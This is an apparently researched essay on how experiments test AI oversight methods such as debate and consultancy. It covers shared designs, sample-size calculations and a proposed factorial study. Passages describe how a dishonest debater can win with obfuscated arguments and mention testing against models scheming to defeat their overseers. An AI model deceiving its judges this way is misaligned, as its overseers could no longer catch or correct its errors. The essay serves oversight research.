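For a while, debate researchers shared most of a design. Michael and colleagues hid a QuALITY story from the judge, compared debate with assigned consultancy and measured the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues kept all three features a few months later. Kenton and colleagues then based their setup and prompts on Khan's wherever they could, and included QuALITY among their tasks to compare their results with existing work.

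Parts of this design are still in use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* took its consultancy baseline from Michael and colleagues but did not hide any text from the judge. Researchers have also reused software. Samuel Arnesen, who led the 2024 study of self-play, wrote the original version of the program that runs the debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

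The shared design helped readers interpret a result in 2024. Khan and colleagues had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Kenton and colleagues mainly used Google's. On hidden texts, debate still beat assigned consultancy, and most judges also did better with debate than with no help. The change of models therefore probably doesn't explain why debate's advantage over the unaided judge mostly disappeared on the other tasks. If Kenton and colleagues had tested only the new tasks, readers could not have told whether the tasks or the models caused the difference. This seems to me the best argument for a standard in the literature, and it came from a study that used the standard as one condition among many.

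But the inherited design also hid, among other important things, the difference between passing on evidence and helping a judge to reason. Experiments can't show that difference if they all hide the text from the judge. Khan and colleagues had some evidence of it. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team reported limited results on other datasets with nothing hidden, where debate did no better than asking the judge directly. The judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters, though, so they did not really test a weaker supervisor.

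Kenton and colleagues had to let the consultant choose which answer to argue for before they could see how judges treat an expert who is usually right. With that change, debate no longer outperformed consultancy.

The standard was also less uniform than it appeared, because teams chose different QuALITY questions and set different lengths for consultancies. Two studies that seemed to share a design could therefore differ in ways that change the judge's score by several points. Such hidden differences may be worse than obvious ones, because researchers are unlikely to adjust for them.

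A fixed set of questions also goes out of date. When Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for tasks for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they found most available benchmarks either were too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys.

The design never spread to the other two kinds of study, though they have more in common than their names suggest. Kenton and colleagues describe their work as a simplified form of sandwiching, with weak models in place of the non-experts and an answer key in place of the experts. They also say that the chat method in the 2022 sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues resembles open consultancy. If that is right, the two studies tested nearly the same oversight method and got different results. In the 2022 study, people who questioned the assistant did better than the assistant alone. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, model judges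 followed their consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The difference could come from the judges, the questions or the feedback that people received after each answer. It has attracted little attention, probably because Bowman and colleagues called their method sandwiching and Kenton and colleagues called theirs consultancy.

### The case that variety helps

Scientists who experiment on animals have argued about standardisation for much longer. Richter, Garner and Würbel (2009), in *Environmental standardization*, challenged the usual view that laboratories should keep cages, ages and handling as uniform as possible so that others can reproduce their results. Using data on the behaviour of several mouse strains in more than one laboratory, they concluded that standardisation was a cause of poor reproducibility. They argued that a treatment may work differently in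 different conditions, so a tightly controlled experiment can give a precise answer that holds only in that laboratory.

The same thing could easily happen with debate. If every team used Khan's questions and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, their results would agree closely, but that might only reflect how GPT-4-Turbo judges arguments about science fiction. A finding that holds when the judge, task and debater change is more valuable than one that ten teams have reproduced with the same prompts.

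An experiment on human behaviour gives a rough measure of how much results can depend on design. Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams to design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They picked 45 of the 95 submitted designs and randomly assigned 18,123 participants among them. Competition had a small harmful effect on average, but the true effect varied a lot across designs, with a standard deviation about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single experiment.

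Call the standard error of one experiment 1 unit. If we use that experiment to estimate the average effect across all reasonable designs, the two sources of error combine to give

√(1² + 1.6²) ≈ 1.9.

The full error bar is therefore nearly twice as wide as the one the researchers would report. Quadrupling the number of participants halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error only falls to √(0.5² + 1.6²) ≈ 1.7. Spending the same money on four different designs, each with the original number of participants, would reduce it to 1.9/2, or about 0.9.

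Nobody knows the equivalent of 1.6 for scalable oversight. It could well be larger, since the tasks range from detective stories to programming and the judges from small open models to people. If it is larger, the four teams in the earlier example would be right to use different designs, as long as they wanted to know whether debate helps in general rather than on QuALITY specifically.

However, this argument supports planned variety, and the variety in oversight research is mostly unplanned. Huber and colleagues gave every team the same hypothesis, assigned participants to designs at random and analysed all the results in the same way. Oversight researchers changed tasks, models, baselines and measures all at once, usually for good reasons specific to each study, and often tested different hypotheses. When two of their results disagree, the data don't show which difference is responsible.

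Even planned variation can improve reproducibility only slightly. In a follow-up by Richter and colleagues (2011), *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, six laboratories deliberately varied the age of their mice and the contents of the cages. This tended to improve agreement between the laboratories, but too weakly to account for the large differences between them, evidently because the researchers had not varied the factors that mattered most.

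### Putting studies on one map

In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2022) propose a way to get the benefits of both approaches in social and behavioural science experiments. They argue that researchers usually test a theory with one experiment at a time and trust that the results will somehow be combined across the literature, which happens inefficiently or not at all. In a typical case, a great many experiments have tested whether groups outperform individuals, but their results are hard to combine because they differ in the task, the people and the way the group works together.

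Their alternative, integrative experiment design, begins with the choices researchers have to make in any experiment on a question. These choices form a space, and each possible experiment is a point in it. Researchers sample points from across the space, including combinations no one would have thought to test, and run all of those experiments in a way that makes the results comparable. They then look for a theory that predicts the results at untested points, test some of those points, and revise the theory. Later experiments can concentrate on regions where theories disagree or predictions are most uncertain.

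This approach only requires teams to describe their designs in the same terms, so that readers can see which choices two studies share. Teams don't have to adopt a single standard experiment. "Debate helps only when the judge lacks information" then becomes a claim about a whole range of designs, and a single well-chosen experiment could contradict it.

The study by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to a systematic comparison of designs. It crossed nine tasks with several judges and oversight methods, and it showed that debate's advantage depended on the setup. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also varied its design systematically, with five experiments on people and more than 40 on models. The researchers changed the type of judge, the number of judges and the way they elicited prior beliefs, but they used the same debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and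 the same ten topics throughout. Neither study covers much of the range of possible designs.

Covering more of the design space would be difficult. A debate or sandwiching study involves at least seven choices, from the task to whether to train anything. With three options for each, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible designs. But a team can calculate several measures from the same verdicts and run several baselines on the same questions, which leaves five choices and 243 combinations. Researchers could test these quickly with model judges if the experiments involved only prompting. With human judges or full training runs, they could test only a small fraction.

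A more serious objection is that a map is only useful if it includes the dimensions that matter. The theory of debate suggests that one of these is how similar the two debaters are, which experimenters rarely vary. In comments on a discussion forum, Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate proposal, explains that recent theoretical work assumes that both debaters can draw on the same heuristics. If one debater is much stronger or just very different, it may make arguments that the other cannot answer. Most experiments use two copies of one model, which fits the assumption but can't show what happens when it fails. A map based only on past experiments would probably leave this dimension out.

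### What if the experiments are all too far from the real problem?

A third view is that the choice between standard and varied designs matters less than the fact that all the designs test systems whose answers people can check. A superhuman or deceptive system may behave quite differently.

Irving made this case in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, which researches the alignment of superintelligence. He expects a sharp change as models pass human ability, and notes that none of the AI companies' evidence comes from models beyond that point. Debate already gives him a reason to think today's models are too weak to be informative. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens of points, but models lose accuracy after a couple of turns and the debate breaks down. He is confident that "we're not in the right regime yet" because a superintelligent model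 would not have this problem.

If he is right, studies keep finding that extra rounds add little mainly because current debaters all share the same weakness. Varying the tasks or judges, however widely, would not have revealed this.

His other example is a failure that most experiments are not designed to detect. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy was to make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long, complicated argument that is false but has no flaw that either debater can locate. The honest debater could say only that something must be wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

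An honest expert might get stuck on an argument with 50 independent steps that each look 98% likely to be sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the expert is right to doubt the conclusion but cannot name a step that is probably wrong. A judge who examines any single step will find it convincing.

This can hardly happen in a debate about why Syme accepted a mission, because the honest debater can quote the passage that explains it. If a standard were built on such questions, its results could stay reassuring indefinitely. Irving believes follow-on experiments have been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the problem, and he hopes for datasets that test for it directly.

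Irving also separates two questions that an experiment with an answer key tends to merge. Debate is a shortcut for a much longer check, in which a person would examine every branch of an argument instead of only the one the debaters choose. The first question is whether the full check would give a good answer, given that people have systematic biases. The second is whether training on the shortcut leads to the same answer. With QuALITY, the answer to the first is mostly yes, since people who read the whole story usually agree with the key, so those experiments almost entirely test the second. The first may be the harder question when people judge something like whether a new safety technique will work, and Irving warns that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

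Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise a related worry about their own benchmark. An oversight method that does well in such tests might work only in domains where the correct answer is available, the only domains where researchers can easily score it.

People can take these limits seriously without thinking the problem is hopeless. Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, at a conference in August 2026 (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Yudkowsky said that current human institutions probably cannot align superintelligent systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving named three ways to learn about future systems: experiments on the most capable models available, small experiments designed to reproduce a particular obstacle, and mathematical models. He wants to do more of the second and third because the AI companies mostly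 do the first.

Barnes's project suggests that knowledge can accumulate without a fixed protocol. According to Irving, the team repeatedly found a flaw in the rules of debate and changed the rules to fix it, until they reached obfuscated arguments and could not find a fix. Averaging the accuracy of those debates would have been pointless, since the rules kept changing. The lasting result was the discovery of a specific way debate can fail, which later theorists have tried to rule out. Irving thinks these experiments set a higher standard for efficacy than some of their successors did. Most later studies have tested whether debate beats a baseline on average, and a method can pass that test even if a determined liar could defeat it.

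I find the third view persuasive as a limit on what any of these experiments can establish, but a shared design would still be useful. If model debates break down after two turns today, we want to know when that changes. The only way to find out is to rerun the same debates, with the same questions and judge, each time a stronger debater appears. Had researchers done this since 2023, they could now say whether extra rounds are becoming more useful. But the studies that tested rounds changed the questions and judges along with the debaters, so we can't tell from their null results whether there is a trend.

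## What would a standard design need?

A standard design could specify only which comparisons to run and what to report, leaving teams to choose their own tasks, models and oversight methods.

Most parts of a standard design already appear in at least one study, but nobody has proposed the full list below. The last column marks additions that go beyond what the named studies did or recommended.

| Item | What it requires | Who did or proposed it | New here |
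|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | Judge and expert each answer the questions alone | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Test human judges too, before deciding who counts as a non-expert |
| Fixed baselines | Unaided judge, open consultancy, blind trust in the expert, and a fully informed judge where something is hidden | Roger; Kenton and colleagues; Recchia and colleagues | Run all four on the same questions |
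| Split results | Separate figures for cases where the expert was right and where it was wrong | Kenton and colleagues | Include extra questions that the expert gets wrong |
| Several measures | Accuracy, a probability score and ASD | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Publish each judge's probabilities, so that others can calculate any measure |
| Randomised answer order | Model judges read both orders, and people see a random one | Khan and colleagues | None |
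| Equal transcript length | The judge reads as many words in consultancy as in debate | Michael and colleagues | None |
| Released transcripts | Every argument, prompt and verdict | Recchia and colleagues, who published their data | Include pilots that failed |

The gap has to be in the skill that the experiment uses. If the judge's job is to check solutions, researchers should measure how well the judge and the critic each check them, as well as how many problems each can solve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends auditing this before relying on debate, and also checking whether the judge verifies what the critic tells it.

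Blind trust is the easiest baseline to measure, because researchers can calculate it from the expert's answers alone. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to beat it.

Splitting the results is harder when experts choose their own answers, because an expert that is right 90% of the time makes only ten errors per hundred questions. Assigned answers give a study equal numbers of right and wrong cases. Researchers could select questions so that half of the expert's own answers are wrong, then reweight the results to match the expert's actual error rate. The reweighting would be only approximate, because a judge who learns that half the answers are wrong will probably check them more carefully than one who expects one in ten to be wrong.

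Released transcripts let other researchers look for a different explanation of a result. Bowman and colleagues shared the conversations from their 2022 sandwiching study, including those from an additional experiment with a stronger model. This allowed Recchia and colleagues to suggest that deference may account for some of the study's MMLU gains.

### What the tasks must offer

A standard design needs a task with answers that researchers can trust without relying on the judge. The judge has to do worse than the expert on the task, and the expert still has to make mistakes. The wrong answers have to be plausible.

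Most of the tasks used so far come with only a label for the correct answer, and a judge can match that label for a bad reason. Suppose a physics solution drops a minus sign in its third step. A judge who rejects it because the final figure looks too large reaches the right verdict, but would miss the same mistake if the final figure looked reasonable.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, released five datasets that can expose this, because experts marked where the errors are or what is wrong:

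| Dataset | Contents | What the experts marked |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 mathematics and science questions, with correct and corrupted solutions | The first wrong step |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly | Problems in the model's reasoning |
| CELS | 452 model-written arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban | Each flawed sentence |
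| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 very difficult science questions, with correct and deceptive solutions | The first wrong step |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, about half with a buggy solution | Problems in arguments about the code |

For GPQA Diamond Plus, the team asked specialists, most with doctorates, to make the deceptive solutions subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. A collection of skilled lies is useful because a debater instructed to lie may do it badly.

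The datasets support two tests. In the first, a model classifies a solution as correct or flawed. In the second, it has to identify the same error as the expert. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was close to the best models on the first test but fell well behind them on the second, a difference that would not appear in a study that recorded only verdicts.

If debate gets worse on harder questions, researchers could also use marked errors to find out why. Judges might find honest arguments harder to follow, or debaters might rely more on false claims because those claims persuade judges. Accuracy would fall in both cases, but only the second would give debaters a reason to be dishonest.

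Expert marking also has limits. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians who reviewed the question chose the official answer, so *FindTheFlaws* reports results only for the other 222. On these, one clinician working alone identified the reference error in 34% of flawed answers. A judge who names a different error from the expert may therefore have found a real error.

Most of the datasets also left models little room to improve from the start. By March 2025, the Lojban questions were the only part on which every model tested was clearly worse than human experts. Those models are now several generations old, so even that gap may have closed.

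### How quickly tasks expire

In May 2026, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were still hard enough to be useful for studying debate. The debaters in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* solved just over 60% of them, and the judges solved at most 29%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score for open-source systems on a private set of puzzles rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

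With 120 puzzles, a debater that solves 62.5% of them makes 45 mistakes for a judge to catch, while one that solves 95.8% makes five. Five mistakes are too few to estimate with much precision how well judges catch errors, whatever statistical method is used.

Researchers can keep using an expired task with older models, because a weak judge can still supervise a middling expert. *FindTheFlaws* defends saturated datasets partly on these grounds. But the results will then apply to a middling expert and are less likely to hold for the next generation of models.

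It is also hard to predict which tasks will last. The trade publication R&D World reports that every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules, when it came out in March 2026. The designers expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model matched and then passed people on that measure within months.

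A specification should also define the software around a model, because that software can change the model's score on the same games. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. R&D World explains that the adapter OpenAI used with an earlier model preserves that model's hidden reasoning between calls. If one team's debaters have such an adapter and another's do not, the two teams are testing different experts even if they use the same model.

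A standard therefore needs a way to produce new tasks as well as a fixed set of questions. Newly written stories, contracts or programs would work, as long as every batch went through the same checks for difficulty and answer reliability.

### Judging research proposals

Tasks without a checkable answer may stay useful for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is calling for benchmarks of this kind and gives research advice as an example. But someone still has to decide which advice is good.

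*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tried to solve this for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did no better than chance.

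Models still trail the experts on *TASTE*, so it meets one requirement that ARC-AGI-2 no longer does. But the expert in a debate has to know something the judge doesn't, and a model that scores 60% is only 10 points above chance. A sandwiching study would first have to show that non-experts score below 60%. For now, *TASTE* looks more useful for finding out when models become good enough at this task to need oversight.

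The labels are also opinions about which proposal is better, and nobody has carried out the proposed research to test them. A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little computation and had no web search. The paper's timetable supports the ten-minute figure, with roughly six minutes of individual work and four of discussion.

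The main problem for oversight experiments is sample size. *TASTE* has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If a study had 92 pairs in each of two conditions and treated the conditions as independent, it could reliably detect an improvement from 60% accuracy only if accuracy rose to about 79%, which is higher than the experts' own rate of agreement.

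Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

A larger alternative already exists for machine learning in general. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals, enough for most purposes, reconstructed from submissions to the ICLR conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. However, the reviewers had read the complete papers, while a judge would see only the proposals. ICLR also publishes its reviews, so some models may have seen the scores in training.

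### How many questions?

Suppose a baseline is right 75% of the time and debate is right 80% of the time. If each condition uses separate questions, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions per condition.

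Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. With that many in each condition and accuracy around 75%, the same formula gives 80% power only for differences of about 15 points, such as 67.5% against 82.5%. A null result on one task would be very weak evidence against a five-point benefit.

Using the same questions in both conditions can reduce the number a great deal, because questions that both conditions get right, or both get wrong, then drop out of the comparison. What remains is the share of questions on which the conditions disagree. Call this share D and the difference in accuracy d. The number of questions needed is then approximately

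n = 7.84 × D / d².

For example, out of 1,000 questions, both conditions might get the same 700 right and the same 150 wrong, while debate alone gets another 100 right and the baseline alone gets the remaining 50 right. Debate still leads by 80% to 75%, but D is only 0.15, so 470 questions are enough.

| Only debate right | Only baseline right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1,100 |
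| 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 7% | 2% | 280 |

The first row shows what we would expect if success in one condition were unrelated to success in the other. In that case, reusing questions across conditions does not reduce the number needed per condition, but it still halves the number the team has to write. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used this kind of paired comparison and kept only questions completed in every condition, so that leaving hard questions unfinished could not improve a condition's results.

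Human judges benefit less, because different people have to answer a question in each condition and differences between them add noise. The number of judges therefore matters as well as the number of questions. Recchia and colleagues simulated their main experiment in advance and found that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 points. This implies that they expected a spread of roughly 13 points between participants. The actual spread was 4 to 6, so the study could have detected an effect of about 3 points on those questions. The study was also limited because GPT-4 had got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, which more participants would not have fixed.

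The split results need the largest samples. An unpaired study needs about 384 wrong answers per condition to detect that a method raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 50%. An expert that is right 90% of the time would have to answer 3,840 questions to give that many wrong answers. If researchers select questions so that half of the expert's answers are wrong, 768 questions are enough.

### One study that crosses the main choices

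A factorial study tests every combination of several design choices, so researchers can see the effect of each one and whether it depends on the others. The version sketched here is new and would independently vary three choices that earlier studies usually changed together.

The task could be multiple-choice questions about a patient's case, with judges who have no medical training. The experts always see the case notes. Half the judges see them too, which leaves a capability gap, and the other half see only the question and the options, which adds an information gap. Half the judges are people and half are models. Each judge answers unaided, after an open consultancy, or after a debate. This makes 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3).

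Every condition would use the same 500 questions, and human and model judges would read the same consultancies and debates, whether or not they could see the notes. If debate helped only when the notes were hidden, the difference could not be due to different questions or debaters. The expert would also open with the same statement in both methods, so they would differ only in what came afterwards.

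The main question is whether debate's lead over open consultancy changes when judges can see the notes. This change is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of debate's average lead across the two settings. If model judges disagree across methods on 15% of questions, as in the example above, the smallest change that 500 questions could detect is about 7 points. For human judges, it is 10 or 11 points if their answers in different conditions are unrelated. The design would miss small effects, but it would easily detect a contrast as large as the one between two studies of debate. In one, debate raised accuracy by 28 points on stories hidden from the judges, and in the other, it raised accuracy by almost nothing on most tasks where judges could see the material.

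An optional training arm would let weak-to-strong results join the comparison. Researchers would take a separate set of training questions and fine-tune copies of one strong model on four sets of labels:

1. the unaided model judge's answers;
2. the same judge's verdicts after open consultancies;
3. its verdicts after debates;
4. the correct answers.

The first copy is an ordinary weak-to-strong student, and the fourth copy's score is the ceiling. All four would then answer the 500 test questions without a judge, to show whether better verdicts produce a better student. Every PGR should use the unaided judge's score as its floor, because if the floor rose with label quality, better labels could lower PGR. Each copy needs several training runs, since a single run may score well by chance.

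That arm trains on fixed labels, so no expert learns to exploit the judge. A harder version could follow a plan from *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Researchers would train a debater and a judge together on tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and train the debater on a task new to the judge. If the judge's verdicts on the new task became reliable as the debater improved, the judge's skill would have carried over to questions whose answers it was never given.

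### Cost, and tuning to the test

The prompted part of this study costs little to run with model judges. Six of the 12 conditions use models and require 3,000 verdicts, or 6,000 if the judge reads the answers in both orders. Human judges would also have to give 3,000 verdicts, which would take 63 people at 48 questions each. At the 20 minutes per question that Recchia and colleagues allowed for research, they would need 1,000 hours in total.

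Reliable answers also take a lot of expert time. The clinicians who worked on *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. At that rate, having two clinicians work on each of 500 questions would take nearly 500 hours, before any unreliable questions were rejected. But teams that share the questions need to do this work only once. The training arm could easily cost more than everything else. Arcadia Alignment's imitation of training cost about $500 per question, which would come to $250,000 for 500 questions.

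A shared test may also tempt people to tune their methods to it. Someone who tries 30 prompts and reports the best will find a gain even if none exists, and in one of the pairings on code, changing the prompt roughly halved debate's advantage. Holding back some questions helps, as does holding back a judge, since a method's score may depend on one model's quirks. *TASTE* is available only on request, which should at least slow its spread into training data. Researchers can also commit to a few hypotheses in advance, as Recchia and colleagues did with three.

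None of this would show whether a method still works against an expert that is trying to defeat it. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* recommends testing debate on the assumption that the models are already scheming against their overseers. Such testing needs a team that is free to look for new attacks, so it should be run alongside the standard test, with its own budget.

The rest should stay free to vary, including the subject matter, models, prompts, number of rounds and how well matched the debaters are. Each team could run a small shared condition alongside its own experiments, with the same questions, judge and baselines every time, and describe its other choices in common terms, as integrative experiment design recommends. The shared condition would show whether two teams' setups produce similar results before anyone compared their new findings.

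### Have researchers adopted a shared benchmark?

QuALITY is the closest thing to a standard design. At least six teams have used it, but only as a source of questions. They filtered the questions differently and chose their own baselines.

SOlib was an attempt to standardise how oversight methods are compared. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues hoped it would let researchers test new methods quickly and compete on the same measure. It is unclear how many other teams have used it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* appeared about a year later and addressed a closely related question, but it used different debate software and scored its judges by macro-F1 instead of ASD.

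The questions in CELS cover the same four subjects as the experiments on confirmation bias, but Recchia and Mangat led both projects, so the overlap is not evidence of wider adoption. SOlib and *FindTheFlaws* also have practical drawbacks, since SOlib's published demonstration covers only school mathematics and most of *FindTheFlaws* is probably too easy for current models. New teams have a good reason to build their own benchmark if nobody updates the existing one.
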